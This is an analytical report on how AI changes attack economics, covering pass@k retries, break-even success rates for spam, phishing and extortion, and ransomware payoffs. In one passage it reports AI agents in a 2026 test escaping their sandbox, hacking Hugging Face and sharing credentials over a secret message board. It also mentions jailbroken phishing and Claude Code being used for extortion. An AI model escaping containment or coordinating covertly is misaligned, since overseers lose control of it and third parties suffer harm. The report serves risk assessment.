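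Few testers can run 10,000 tries per task. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller sample. They fit a beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem, then use it to predict coverage at high numbers of tries. When checked against 10,000 real tries per problem, their predictions were more accurate than those from earlier methods, one of which extends a straight line through the first results. They also give more of the sample to the hardest problems, because the easy ones show almost nothing about what happens after a thousand tries.

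The method assumes that each problem has a fixed chance of success above zero, so the predicted coverage keeps rising towards 100 percent as tries increase, even if some problems are impossible for the model. I would be cautious about applying such a forecast to cyberattacks, where a missing skill or a properly repaired flaw could leave a model with no chance of success.

### Recognising a success

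More tries help only an actor who can tell which of them worked. Brown and colleagues distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one try is correct, from precision, the ability to pick out the correct answers. On 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage was 82.9 percent with 100 tries per problem and 98.4 percent with 10,000. But a user who doesn't know the answer has to choose one. Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer, which discards the rare correct answers that extra tries produce, and also using a second model to score the answers. From 100 to 10,000 tries, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5 percent to 41.4 percent.

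Programs and formal proofs are easier to check because a computer can test them, though the tests can also give wrong results. Brown and colleagues found that on 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests could pass a solution on one run and fail the same solution on another.

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes repeated attempts to find a flaw in real code. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, had already found the flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It was a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory it has released. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of the relevant code, told it to look for flaws of this type, and repeated the request 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28, though these published figures add up to 102.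 Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

If each run has an 8 percent chance of finding the flaw, ten runs have a 57 percent chance of finding it at least once, and fifty runs have a 98 percent chance. Heelan could count the hits because he already knew the answer. Someone who didn't would have 36 reports of flaws, 8 of them correct, and would conclude that the code was safe if they went by majority vote. If they could act on only one report and picked it at random, they would have a 22 percent chance of picking a correct one, and a thousand more runs would not improve that chance.

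Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines. It found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but another report described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about. He estimates the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. At that ratio, checking enough reports to find one real flaw costs $25,000 if an expert charges $500 per report, as in the earlier example, but $50 if an automatic test can check each one for $1. Heelan told a reader that it doesn't matter if the model produces "99% nonsense" when the user has a way to verify results and can filter it out.

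Models have improved a great deal since then. In January 2026, Heelan reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that AI agents had built more than 40 distinct exploits across six test scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. An exploit is also easier to check than a report of a flaw, since the attacker can run it against a private copy of the software. Heelan expects that a group's ability to break into networks and stay there will soon depend on its "token throughput over time", meaning how much model output it can buy, rather than on how many hackers it employs. This is more convincing for breaking in than for staying there, because an intruder who sees no reaction can't easily tell whether the defenders have noticed nothing or are quietly watching.

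Boyi Wei and other Princeton researchers argue more broadly in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that cybersecurity tasks often come with their own success signals, because "you either breached the system or you didn't". An attacker can therefore retry automatically and use the feedback to improve. This holds well for gaining access to a machine but less well for what follows, since stolen files may be worthless or planted as decoys. Fraudsters have a similar problem with victims who reply but never pay. Someone would have to do laboratory work to find out whether a model's instructions for making a biological weapon were right, so a thousand different answers could help an unskilled person no more than one would.

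A success signal may also help explain why extra spending benefits attackers and defenders differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and worked out which would have failed under a cap of $0.80 each. Success rose with the budget, though much more for some models than for others. On a test of defensive security work, spending more and using tools more brought no meaningful improvement. The extra money on Cybench typically paid for longer exploration and more commands, and each command in a hacking challenge gives the model something to react to. These runs were longer, not repeated, so they are only indirect evidence about retries.

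### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

The calculations so far treat each try as independent of the ones before it. Brown and colleagues kept the tries in their experiments separate, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which a model learns from its previous tries. Attackers have no reason to keep their tries separate or to avoid learning from them.

Attackers who learn even a little from each failure can be much more likely to succeed eventually. At a constant 2 percent, 20 tries have a 33 percent chance of at least one success. If each failure raises the chance of the next try by a tenth, so that 2 percent becomes 2.2 percent and then 2.42 percent, 20 tries have a 70 percent chance. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. If each failure lowers the chance of the next try by a tenth, starting from 2 percent, even unlimited tries have only an 18 percent chance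 of success.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), the paper behind Wei's article, compared simple retries with a method that rewrites the model's instructions after each failure. Rewriting worked better for the same amount of computing, which cost less than $36 in total. The paper concludes that pass@k scores from simple retries understate the threat. It also distinguishes between settings where an attacker can restart from a clean state and settings where earlier actions leave lasting changes, and Wei recommends assessing the two separately. Practice challenges usually allow a clean restart but a company's live network usually doesn't, so gains measured on practice challenges may not carry over to a live network.

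An intrusion in July 2026 provides evidence from outside the laboratory. During an internal OpenAI test with safeguards switched off, AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 and reports that "most actions went nowhere". The failures were not independent, because the agents returned to earlier leads and switched channels when they were blocked. Their temporary working environments kept resetting, but the agents rebuilt their tools each time and carried on.

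The agents also passed on what they had learned. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes an analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, that focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. According to lucavauda, the messages included credentials and techniques, which a later run inherited from earlier ones. One early success also let the agents read source code, where they found the weakness that let them run their own commands.

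The 17,600 actions in the intrusion were steps in one connected campaign, so they shouldn't be counted as 17,600 attempts with one success. We can't tell from a single campaign how often another would succeed, but this one shows that failed and partial tries can contribute to a later success, which the pass@k formula rules out.

Keeping partial progress can be worth more than a higher success rate. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 46 percent chance of success, so the whole attack has about a 2 percent chance. An attacker who has to start over after every failure needs about 90 tries at individual steps, on average, to complete all five. One who can resume from the last completed step needs about 11. An evaluation that restarts the model after each failure would give a success rate of about 2 percent for both attackers.

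Saved progress doesn't help if the model can't do one of the steps at all. lucavauda points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps is the product of the chances of each step, so if one step has no chance of success, neither does the chain, however many times the attacker tries. The attacker then needs another route, a better model, or a person who can do the missing step.

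## How the number of targets lowers the rate an attacker needs

For an attacker who tries each of many targets once, only the average success rate matters. The lowest average that still makes the attack worthwhile depends largely on how many targets the attacker can try with the same preparation.

### The break-even rate

Suppose an attacker spends F on preparation, such as tools and address lists, and then c on each of N targets. Each success brings in v on average, after the expense of collecting the money. With a success rate of p, the attack brings in N × p × v and costs F + N × c. Dividing both by N × v shows that the attack pays when:

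p > (c + F/N) / v

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. In an invented example, an attacker spends $10,000 on preparation and one cent per target, and gains $500 from each success. With 1,000 targets, preparation adds $10 to the one-cent cost of each target, so the attacker needs a success rate of about 2 percent to break even. With a million targets, preparation adds only one cent per target, and a rate of 0.004 percent, or one success in 25,000, is enough.

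| Targets | Preparation cost per target | Break-even success rate | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | 2% | 20 |
| 10,000 | $1 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 100,000 | 10 cents | 0.022% | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 cent | 0.004% | 40 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1 cents | 0.0022% | 220 |

Going from 1,000 targets to a million cuts the break-even rate by a factor of 500 but only doubles the number of paying victims the attacker needs. Extra targets beyond a million help less. Each one still costs a cent, so the break-even rate can't fall below c / v, which is 0.002 percent here.

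That floor is much higher when each target takes human work. If the same attacker spends $20 of labour on each target, the break-even rate is 6 percent with 1,000 targets and still 4 percent with a million, because adding targets lowers only the fixed cost per target.

The formula also gives the shortest list that makes an attack worthwhile:

N > F / (p × v − c)

In the one-cent example, an attacker with a 2 percent success rate needs about 1,000 targets, one with 0.1 percent needs about 20,000, and one with 0.01 percent needs 250,000. At 0.002 percent or below, no number of targets is enough.

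The fixed cost affects whether an attack is worth starting, but not when to stop. Once the tools exist, the attacker gains from any further target whose own chance of success, multiplied by v, exceeds c. Attackers who start with the easiest targets will succeed less often as they go on, so a campaign can make money overall while its last hundred thousand targets lose money.

### One sale in 12 million emails

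Spam shows how low a workable success rate can be. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured the rate inside Storm, a criminal network of hijacked computers (a botnet). They ran eight of the relay machines that passed orders from Storm's operators to the computers sending the spam. As the orders went through, the researchers changed the links in the messages so that anyone who clicked reached the researchers' own servers.

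Those servers hosted harmless copies of the criminals' sites. One was an online pharmacy, and the others offered a harmless program in place of the one that would have added the visitor's computer to the botnet. The researchers counted how many people reached the pharmacy's purchase page or ran the program. They excluded visits by automated crawlers, which made 87 percent of the non-image requests to the pharmacy site.

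The experiment covered 469 million emails in March and April 2008, roughly 1.5 percent of Storm's output according to the project's slides, also titled *Spamalytics*. The pharmacy campaign sent about 348 million emails and produced 28 visits to the purchase page, or one per 12.4 million emails. Some of those 28 people might never have paid. The two malware campaigns had a much higher success rate, with 541 runs of the program from 122 million emails, or one per 226,000.

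In the pharmacy campaign, about one email in 33,000 brought a human visitor to the site, and about one visitor in 375 reached the purchase page. Overall, about one email in 12 million led to the purchase page. Kanich and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that put the lowest profitable response rate at one in a million, about 12 times the measured rate.

Whether one sale per 12.4 million emails was profitable depends on what the sender spent. At the retail price Kanich and colleagues cite, just under $80 per million emails, each sale would have cost up to $990. Buytaert's *Spamalytics*, a blog post on press coverage of the study, puts a big spam network's revenue at more than $3.5 million a year. If that figure scales up the study's 28 sales to the whole botnet for a year, each sale was worth about $100. Someone who rented the botnet at the retail price would then have lost almost $900 on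 each sale.

The campaign could make money only if sending a million emails cost less than about $8. If the spammer earned a commission, usually 40 to 50 percent according to Kanich and colleagues, the limit was around $4. Storm's owners may well have kept their costs below that, since other people's computers did the sending. Spammers who paid to use the botnet could therefore have lost money at a success rate that was profitable for its owners.

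For the same gain per sale, the break-even rate for direct mail is about 3,000 times as high as for spam, because letters cost about 3,000 times the retail price of spam. Kanich and colleagues cite a cost of at least $250 per thousand letters and an average response rate of 2.15 percent.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Criminals don't attack everyone in every way that works, even though such tiny success rates can be profitable. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains why in several papers. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that two billion internet users can't all face a determined attacker who tries everything until something works, the usual assumption in security engineering, because there are far fewer attackers than users. Attackers who want money also have to make a profit on average, counting the failed attacks and the work of finding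 victims and collecting from them.

Herley separates attacks by how their cost grows. In a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost. In a non-scalable attack, the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets, because each one takes some effort. Herley considers most types of attack non-scalable, since any attack that involves research on the victim or a long conversation is non-scalable. Millions of people see a scalable attack, which alerts defenders and attracts competing criminals, so p and v tend to fall.

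Attackers who put effort into each target reach far fewer people, so they must earn more from each. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that they need victims who are worth well above the average and whom they can identify. Wealth and fame suit these attackers because both are concentrated in a few people. But that concentration also leaves the great majority of users below the average and not worth the effort, which helps explain why people with poor security so often escape harm.

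*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally open its owner's bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Suppose each name takes $2 of work and one in a thousand opens an account worth $500. The attacker then earns an average of 50 cents per target, a net loss of $1.50, however many people are targeted. A test of the technique on a single account could still succeed and look alarming.

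#### The cost of chasing the wrong people

An attacker could succeed more often by approaching only the people likely to pay, but those people are hard to identify. Suppose a fraction d of the population would pay, and the attacker needs a fraction T of approaches to succeed, where T is the floor c / v. The signs the attacker uses to choose targets must then be at least T / d times as common among people who would pay as among those who wouldn't. If one person in 10,000 would pay and the attacker needs one success in 20 approaches, the signs must be at least 500 times as common.

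Few tests are that good. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley gives the example of mammograms, which flag a woman with cancer about 14.5 times as often as one without, after decades of work and with millions of cases to learn from. An attacker who could identify victims as accurately would get one paying victim from roughly 690 approaches. A stricter standard would miss most of the people who would have paid. According to Herley, a tenfold fall in the share of viable victims can therefore reduce the number an attacker finds a thousandfold.

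This is also Herley's answer to the question in that title. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply takes up the fraudster's time. An absurd story puts off everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay. Suppose a plausible email draws 1,000 replies, each reply takes $20 worth of work, and 10 of them lead to a payment of $500. The fraudster loses $15,000. If a ridiculous email draws only 100 replies but 8 lead to a payment, the fraudster makes $2,000.

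There is little evidence for this explanation. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails actually succeed. The Nigerian story may be what poor and inexperienced fraudsters can afford, while better-funded ones earn more with other stories. The arithmetic of false positives still holds, but these emails don't prove that fraudsters calculate this way.

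Collecting the money is another obstacle. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer once someone notices it, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. Herley argues that the supply of mules, rather than of passwords, limits this kind of theft, and that this explains why stolen passwords reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. An estimate of v based on the balance in a victim's account would be far too high.

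### Trials of AI-written phishing and scams

Herley's distinction between scalable and non-scalable attacks depends on how much it costs to give each target individual attention. A language model can read about a person and write to them for a few cents, which would make some non-scalable attacks scalable. Experiments have tested how well this works for phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into clicking a link or giving up information.

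*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities. They expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know that the researchers would send phishing emails or track their clicks. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, including a fully automated one in which an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email to match. The table includes the human time per target assumed in the paper's economic analysis.

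| Type of email | Clicked the link | Assumed human time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% | 15 minutes |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes |
| Fully automated AI | 54% | 1 minute |
| AI with human corrections | 56% | about 4 minutes |

The groups had only about 25 people each, so the similar results for AI and human experts are approximate. The difference in cost is clearer. Doing the research and writing by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes per target, while the AI did the same job for roughly four cents.

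To work out whether such emails pay, Heiding and colleagues assumed that each successful fraud earns $136. They had no data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so they used conversion rates from ordinary online marketing, which had a median of 2.35 percent and ranged from 0.6 to 7.9 percent. They estimated that building the tool would take 260 hours of an engineer's time and cost $16,120. At the median conversion rate, the attack would break even at 10,213 targets. The break-even point would fall to 2,859 targets at the highest rate and rise to 54,123 at the lowest.

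The formula from the start of this section gives almost the same answer. If 54 percent of people click and 2.35 percent of those pay, about 1.26 percent of emails earn $136, which averages $1.72 per email. Each email costs about 14 cents, made up of 5 cents for the model and the sending address and 9 cents for a minute of labour at Russian wages. That leaves $1.58 per email towards the $16,120. With a million targets, the share of emails that must lead to a payment for the attacker to break even falls to 0.12 percent. The attacker could reach that with a click rate of 5 percent, about a tenth of the rate in the trial.

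On the same assumptions, the human experts' emails lose about a dollar per target, however many people receive them. But this comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the experts wrote one email about a research project and sent it to everyone in their group, so half an hour of writing came to little more than a minute per person. Heiding and colleagues doubt that a single email would do as well with a larger and more varied group, which is plausible, though their trial doesn't test it.

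The conversion rate is the weakest part of the estimate. People who click on a food advertisement may behave very differently from people who click on a phishing link. The analysis also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which was Herley's main point about stolen passwords. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high for this reason.

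A later trial used cheaper, less personal emails and found a much lower rate. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 emails written by commercial AI models to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people clicked a link, 11 percent of the volunteers but only 4.5 percent of the emails. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, so they may have been more careful than usual. Emails from Meta's model had the highest click rate, with 8 clicks from 91 emails, while those from DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models got none from 40 and 33. These numbers are too small to rank the models at phishing.

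With the same assumed conversion rate and gain, a 4.5 percent click rate earns about 14 cents per email, which would barely cover the cost of a personalised email in the earlier trial. But a template email might cost one cent to send and would then return 14 times its cost, so templates could work well for an attacker with an almost unlimited list of addresses. The personalised version earns far more per target, but sending it to the 5,000 employees of a single company would bring in only about $7,900, less than half the cost of building the tool. Personalised emails would suit an attacker who already had the tool or could use it on several companies.

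Fraud that relies on a long conversation is harder to test. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages with a human and an AI for seven days, as they might with a romance fraudster, and trusted the AI more. After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of 22 participants identified it, but by then a real victim might already have paid. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which an automated telephone caller obtained sensitive information at substantial rates. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated AI-written emails based on a target's social media as less suspicious than real phishing emails aimed at particular people.

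These studies measure trust and suspicion more than payments, so they don't provide a value of p. They are still relevant to Herley's fraudster, who couldn't afford to answer 1,000 replies. If an AI handles each conversation for 50 cents, the plausible email that lost $15,000 would make $4,500, compared with $3,950 for the ridiculous one. A fraudster with an AI would therefore have no reason to deter doubtful victims, and would send the plausible email and defraud two more people.

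### Neglected software and tailored extortion

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to hacking. Nicholas Carlini also worked on the Mythos Preview searches described earlier, but this paper predates them and concerns much weaker models. Its starting point is a simple formula:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

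The last term is F in this report's notation. Because F has been large, criminals have had to choose between attacking many targets and putting a lot of work into each one. Some use the same attack on millions of people, as with ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Others focus on a single valuable target such as a bank. Carlini and colleagues argue that AI could let attackers do both, because it lowers the cost of finding flaws in software that few people use and of working out what each victim would pay for.

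An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Attackers and most honest researchers have therefore left small programs alone. To see what flaws remained in such programs, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, including 3 of high severity.

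The search cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. Someone also has to check the 54 reports, which at $20 each would raise the cost to $450 per serious flaw. If an attacker could reach all 1,000 users of an extension, each user would have to be worth 45 cents to cover this, or 9 cents to cover the search alone. Herley cites a market price of 10 to 18 cents for a hijacked computer in a rich country, and a flaw in an extension usually gives an attacker less than control of the whole computer. Carlini and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind were unlikely to pay in 2025.

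Much of that obstacle has since gone. The models tested then couldn't build an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, but models in 2026 can build and test exploits for some software by themselves. This reduces the cost of checking flaws as well as finding them, so an attacker can treat the programs themselves as targets and search thousands of them, without caring which ones have flaws.

For extortion, the paper's main example is the Enron emails, about half a million messages that 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company sent or received. Carlini and colleagues sorted the messages by employee and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe everyone each employee wrote to. The model worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Running the model on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, so a blackmailer who found nothing else would have needed that much from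 this one man to break even.

But prices were falling quickly. On the simpler task of finding passwords in the emails, GPT-4o mini did better than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. If reading everyone's mail cost $30 instead of $3,000, the blackmailer would need to make only $30 from the same discovery to break even. Tailoring an attack used to raise both v and c, and the increase in c usually cancelled the benefit. Once tailoring hardly raises c, a criminal can base each demand on whatever that victim is most willing to pay for.

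Model errors do little harm to this kind of business. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 1 or 10 percent of attempted exploits fail because the flaw the model reported doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 1 or 10 percent of the value. The loss stays that small only if each failure has only minor consequences for the attacker. That is true for most of the attacks in this section, but it wouldn't be for a spy inside a ministry.

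#### Seventeen organisations in a month

A criminal case from the same year similarly combined breadth and depth. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one operator who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including health providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The operator appears to have chosen them by opportunity. Claude Code scanned thousands of internet-facing systems for weaknesses, and the operator targeted organisations where it found some.

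The demands, by contrast, were tailored to each victim. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's own figures and the regulations the victim might have broken. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Before AI could do this, a person would have had to read the files of all 17 organisations, and a criminal working alone would probably have sent every victim the same demand.

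Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid, what the operation cost, or how many attempts failed, so nobody can calculate p or the profit from its account. But a single payment of the lowest demand would have covered a cost of $4,400 per organisation. That is several times the $965 per success in Irregular's network task, though a real intrusion involves more work than the test did.

The case doesn't show how much AI added, because the operator might have managed some of these attacks without it. Anthropic believes one person achieved what would previously have taken a team. The operator also depended on an account that Anthropic could close, and Anthropic did close it.

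### Whether criminals need new methods

A low break-even rate doesn't show that AI is dangerous if attackers could already reach the same rate without it, and criminals had cheap methods long before language models. Spam cost less than $80 per million emails in 2008. A model that writes a message for a tenth of a cent saves a spammer nothing, because the cost of writing one message was already close to zero when spread over 350 million recipients. Novice hackers can download scripts that other people have written and tested. Even in the trial by Heiding and colleagues, a single email written by an expert did as well as AI emails written for each person.

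The best evidence for this objection comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which used a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years, to study how their users were using AI. It found that many were interested in AI but that it had caused little disruption. AI had not greatly lowered the skill needed to start, and beginners got less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts. Most of those who used AI for programming already had the skills, and they used it for ordinary work such as checking for errors.

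However, Hughes and colleagues found that AI was catching on for fake social media accounts, schemes to manipulate search results, writing approach emails, and some romance fraud. All of these involve many targets, low returns on each, and a lot of repetitive work. Hughes and colleagues note that many criminal businesses struggle to grow because of boring work such as administration and dealing with customers. AI can lower the high c of a romance fraudster who pays people to chat, but it can save almost nothing for a spammer whose only cost is sending email.

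The objection therefore holds for bulk spam and, on the evidence up to early 2026, for most novice hackers, but not for fraud that used to need a human operator. The forum study may also understate adoption, since it leaves out organised crime groups and states. Heiding and Lermen worked alongside Reuters journalists who documented criminal compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs forced people they had abducted to use language models to defraud others. These operations depend on conversation, and their managers have little reason to discuss their methods on a hackers' forum.

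Different evidence may also explain why Hughes and colleagues disagree with Anthropic, whose report describes people with few technical skills developing ransomware. Anthropic picked striking cases from its own users, which can show that something is possible but not that it is common. Hughes and colleagues could see what was common among people who post on forums, but might miss a capable operator who never mentions the subject. Their results also depend on safeguards, which they found were helping to limit new kinds of harm. Criminals can avoid those safeguards by using open-weight models.

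Police figures from later in 2026 suggest much wider use. *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Interpol blames AI for a surge in cybercrime on the continent, with losses doubling. The share of crimes involving AI can overstate its effect, because a fraud may be counted as AI crime when the fraudster only used a chatbot to correct the spelling of an old email and earned no more than before. To measure uplift, we would need to know how many of these crimes would have happened without AI.

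Total losses have the same limitation. *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026) cites US Federal Trade Commission figures that put fraud losses at $15.9 billion in 2025, up 27 percent from 2024. The increase is consistent with AI making fraud more profitable, but also with better reporting or more people shopping and investing online. Data on what fraudsters spend per victim would be more useful, because a fall in that cost would show that targets once too expensive to pursue were becoming worth the effort.

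## How the spread of payoffs changes the answer

The break-even rate depends on v, the average gain from a success, but a small operation may never earn that average if payoffs are very uneven. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts and each attempt costs $10, so a success costs $500 on average. If 999 of every 1,000 successes yield $100 and one yields $1 million, the average yield is about $1,100 and the average profit per success is about $600. However, a $100 success loses $400 on average.

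The table assumes that each success has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing the large payoff. A crew that manages 20 successes spends $10,000 and has a 2 percent chance of getting the large payoff, which would put it about $992,000 ahead. Otherwise it collects $2,000, for a net loss of $8,000. A group that manages 10,000 successes can expect about ten large payoffs and will almost certainly make money.

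| Successes | Total cost | Average profit | Chance of losing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10,000 | $12,000 | 98% |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | $5 million | $6 million | 3% |

The crew and the large group use the same model at the same price. The large group can rely on the average yield of $1,100 per success, so it breaks even at a success rate of 0.9 percent. The crew will probably get only $100 successes, so it would need a rate of 10 percent to break even. At a rate of 2 percent, the group would therefore make a comfortable profit, but most crews would lose heavily.

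The crew could keep going until it gets a large payoff, but it would need capital to cover its losses until then. An even chance of one large payoff requires about 690 successes, by which time the crew will have lost $277,000 on the ordinary ones. A 90 percent chance requires about 2,300 successes and $920,000 in losses.

It makes little difference to the public whether one group achieves 1,000 successes or fifty crews achieve 20 each, because the number of victims is the same. On average, one of the fifty crews gets the $1 million and the other 49 lose $8,000 each. If the losers give up, the attacks will dwindle, but stories about the winner could attract new crews, much as people keep buying lottery tickets at far worse odds. An evaluator shouldn't assume that an attack is harmless just because most people who try it would lose money.

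The crew would do much better if it could recognise valuable targets in advance. Suppose a model can pick out 1 percent of targets, and the large one is always among them. Each success then has a one-in-ten chance of paying $1 million, and 20 successes give the crew an 88 percent chance of at least one such payoff. These targets may be better defended, but the crew would be better off than before even if its success rate fell from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, because the 20 successes would cost $100,000 and bring in $2 million on average. Herley's work suggests that few signs of wealth are this accurate, though cryptocurrency is a partial exception because the balances of many accounts are public.

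### What ransomware victims pay

Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware and extortion, publishes the average and median ransom its clients pay each quarter. The table combines figures from Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The first-quarter figures are calculated from the percentage changes Coveware gives for the second quarter.

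| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment | Average divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $591,988 | $325,000 | 1.8 |
| Q1 2026 | about $681,000 | about $300,000 | 2.3 |
| Q2 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 | 12.5 |
| Q3 2026 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 | 2.6 |

In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment nearly tripled while the median halved. Coveware attributes the gap mainly to a handful of unusually large payments, especially from law firms whose records a group called Silent Ransom had stolen. Silent Ransom's methods are labour-intensive, with members phoning employees while posing as technical support and sometimes walking into offices. A gang that sent the same malware to thousands of small firms that quarter should not have expected to earn the $1.9 million average from each firm that paid.

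These figures leave out victims who refuse to pay, who are now the majority. In the second quarter, only 15 percent of Coveware's clients paid when the attacker had stolen data without locking any files, and the rate rose slightly in the third quarter. Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) gives similar figures from GuidePoint, a security company that handled 29 negotiations in the same quarter. About six of those clients paid, at an average of $321,000 each, or roughly $66,000 per negotiation across all 29.

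If each victim has a 21 percent chance of paying, a gang with five victims has about a 31 percent chance of getting nothing, but a gang with twenty has only a 1 percent chance. Refusals are therefore a much smaller problem for a modest gang than the one-in-a-thousand payoff was for the crew. Encrypting victims' data also improves the odds of payment. In a survey by the security company Sophos (2026), 48 percent of organisations paid after attackers encrypted their data.

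Estimates of a typical ransom depend heavily on which victims are in the sample. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the median was $59,556 in 2025, up from $12,738 in 2024, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Coveware's median for the last quarter of 2025 was more than five times as high, presumably because small victims seldom hire a specialist negotiator like Coveware. An evaluator who used Coveware's figure to model an amateur gang would probably set the break-even rate much too low. Chainalysis also found that 28 percent of victims paid in 2025. It had traced about $820 million in payments when The Record published *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

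Payoffs can also collapse while attackers remain just as good at breaking in. CL0P, a ransomware gang, has run five campaigns in which it exploited an unknown flaw in widely used business software, stole data from as many of its users as possible and demanded money from each. The exploit for the first campaign, in 2021, reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that about 25 percent of the more than 100 victims paid, which probably earned the gang tens of millions of dollars. In a campaign in early 2023, close to 20 percent of 100 to 150 victims paid. Later that year, CL0P reached 2,000 to 3,000 organisations through a file-transfer program called MOVEit, but only about 2.5 percent paid.

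If that estimate applies to all the organisations affected, MOVEit still produced 50 to 75 payments, which may have been more than either earlier campaign. The large number of targets made up for the low payment rate, but it could not do so in 2024, when CL0P hit several hundred organisations and Coveware recorded no payments among the cases it handled. The fifth campaign, in 2025, also earned very little, even though the stolen data was often sensitive. Victims had learned that paying did not free them from their legal duties or stop criminals from keeping the data, and a test of hacking ability would not have detected the resulting fall in payments.

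### Thefts of cryptocurrency and the size of data breaches

Gains from stealing cryptocurrency are even more uneven. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, which took $972 million in total. The average was $4.7 million, but the median was $219,000. Two thefts in April, from the financial services Drift and KelpDAO, accounted for $577 million, or 59 percent of the money. TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, links both to North Korea.

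These figures are consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts follow a bell curve. For a log-normal distribution:

average / median = exp(σ² / 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. The average is about 21 times the median, so σ is about 2.5. With that much spread, one theft in nine would reach the average, and the largest 1 percent would bring in about 55 percent of the money. Drift and KelpDAO made up 1 percent of the hacks and 59 percent of the money.

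Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found the same kind of distribution in the size of data breaches, as lucavauda notes. Trends are hard to see in such a distribution because a few enormous breaches can raise a yearly average without any change in what attackers usually achieve. According to Pacific Standard's *The Non-Rise of the Massive Data Breach*, the researchers used a model to estimate that a typical malicious breach had shrunk slightly, from about 5,200 records in 2005 to about 4,600 in 2015, even though breaches appeared to have been growing since 2012 in a plot of yearly averages.

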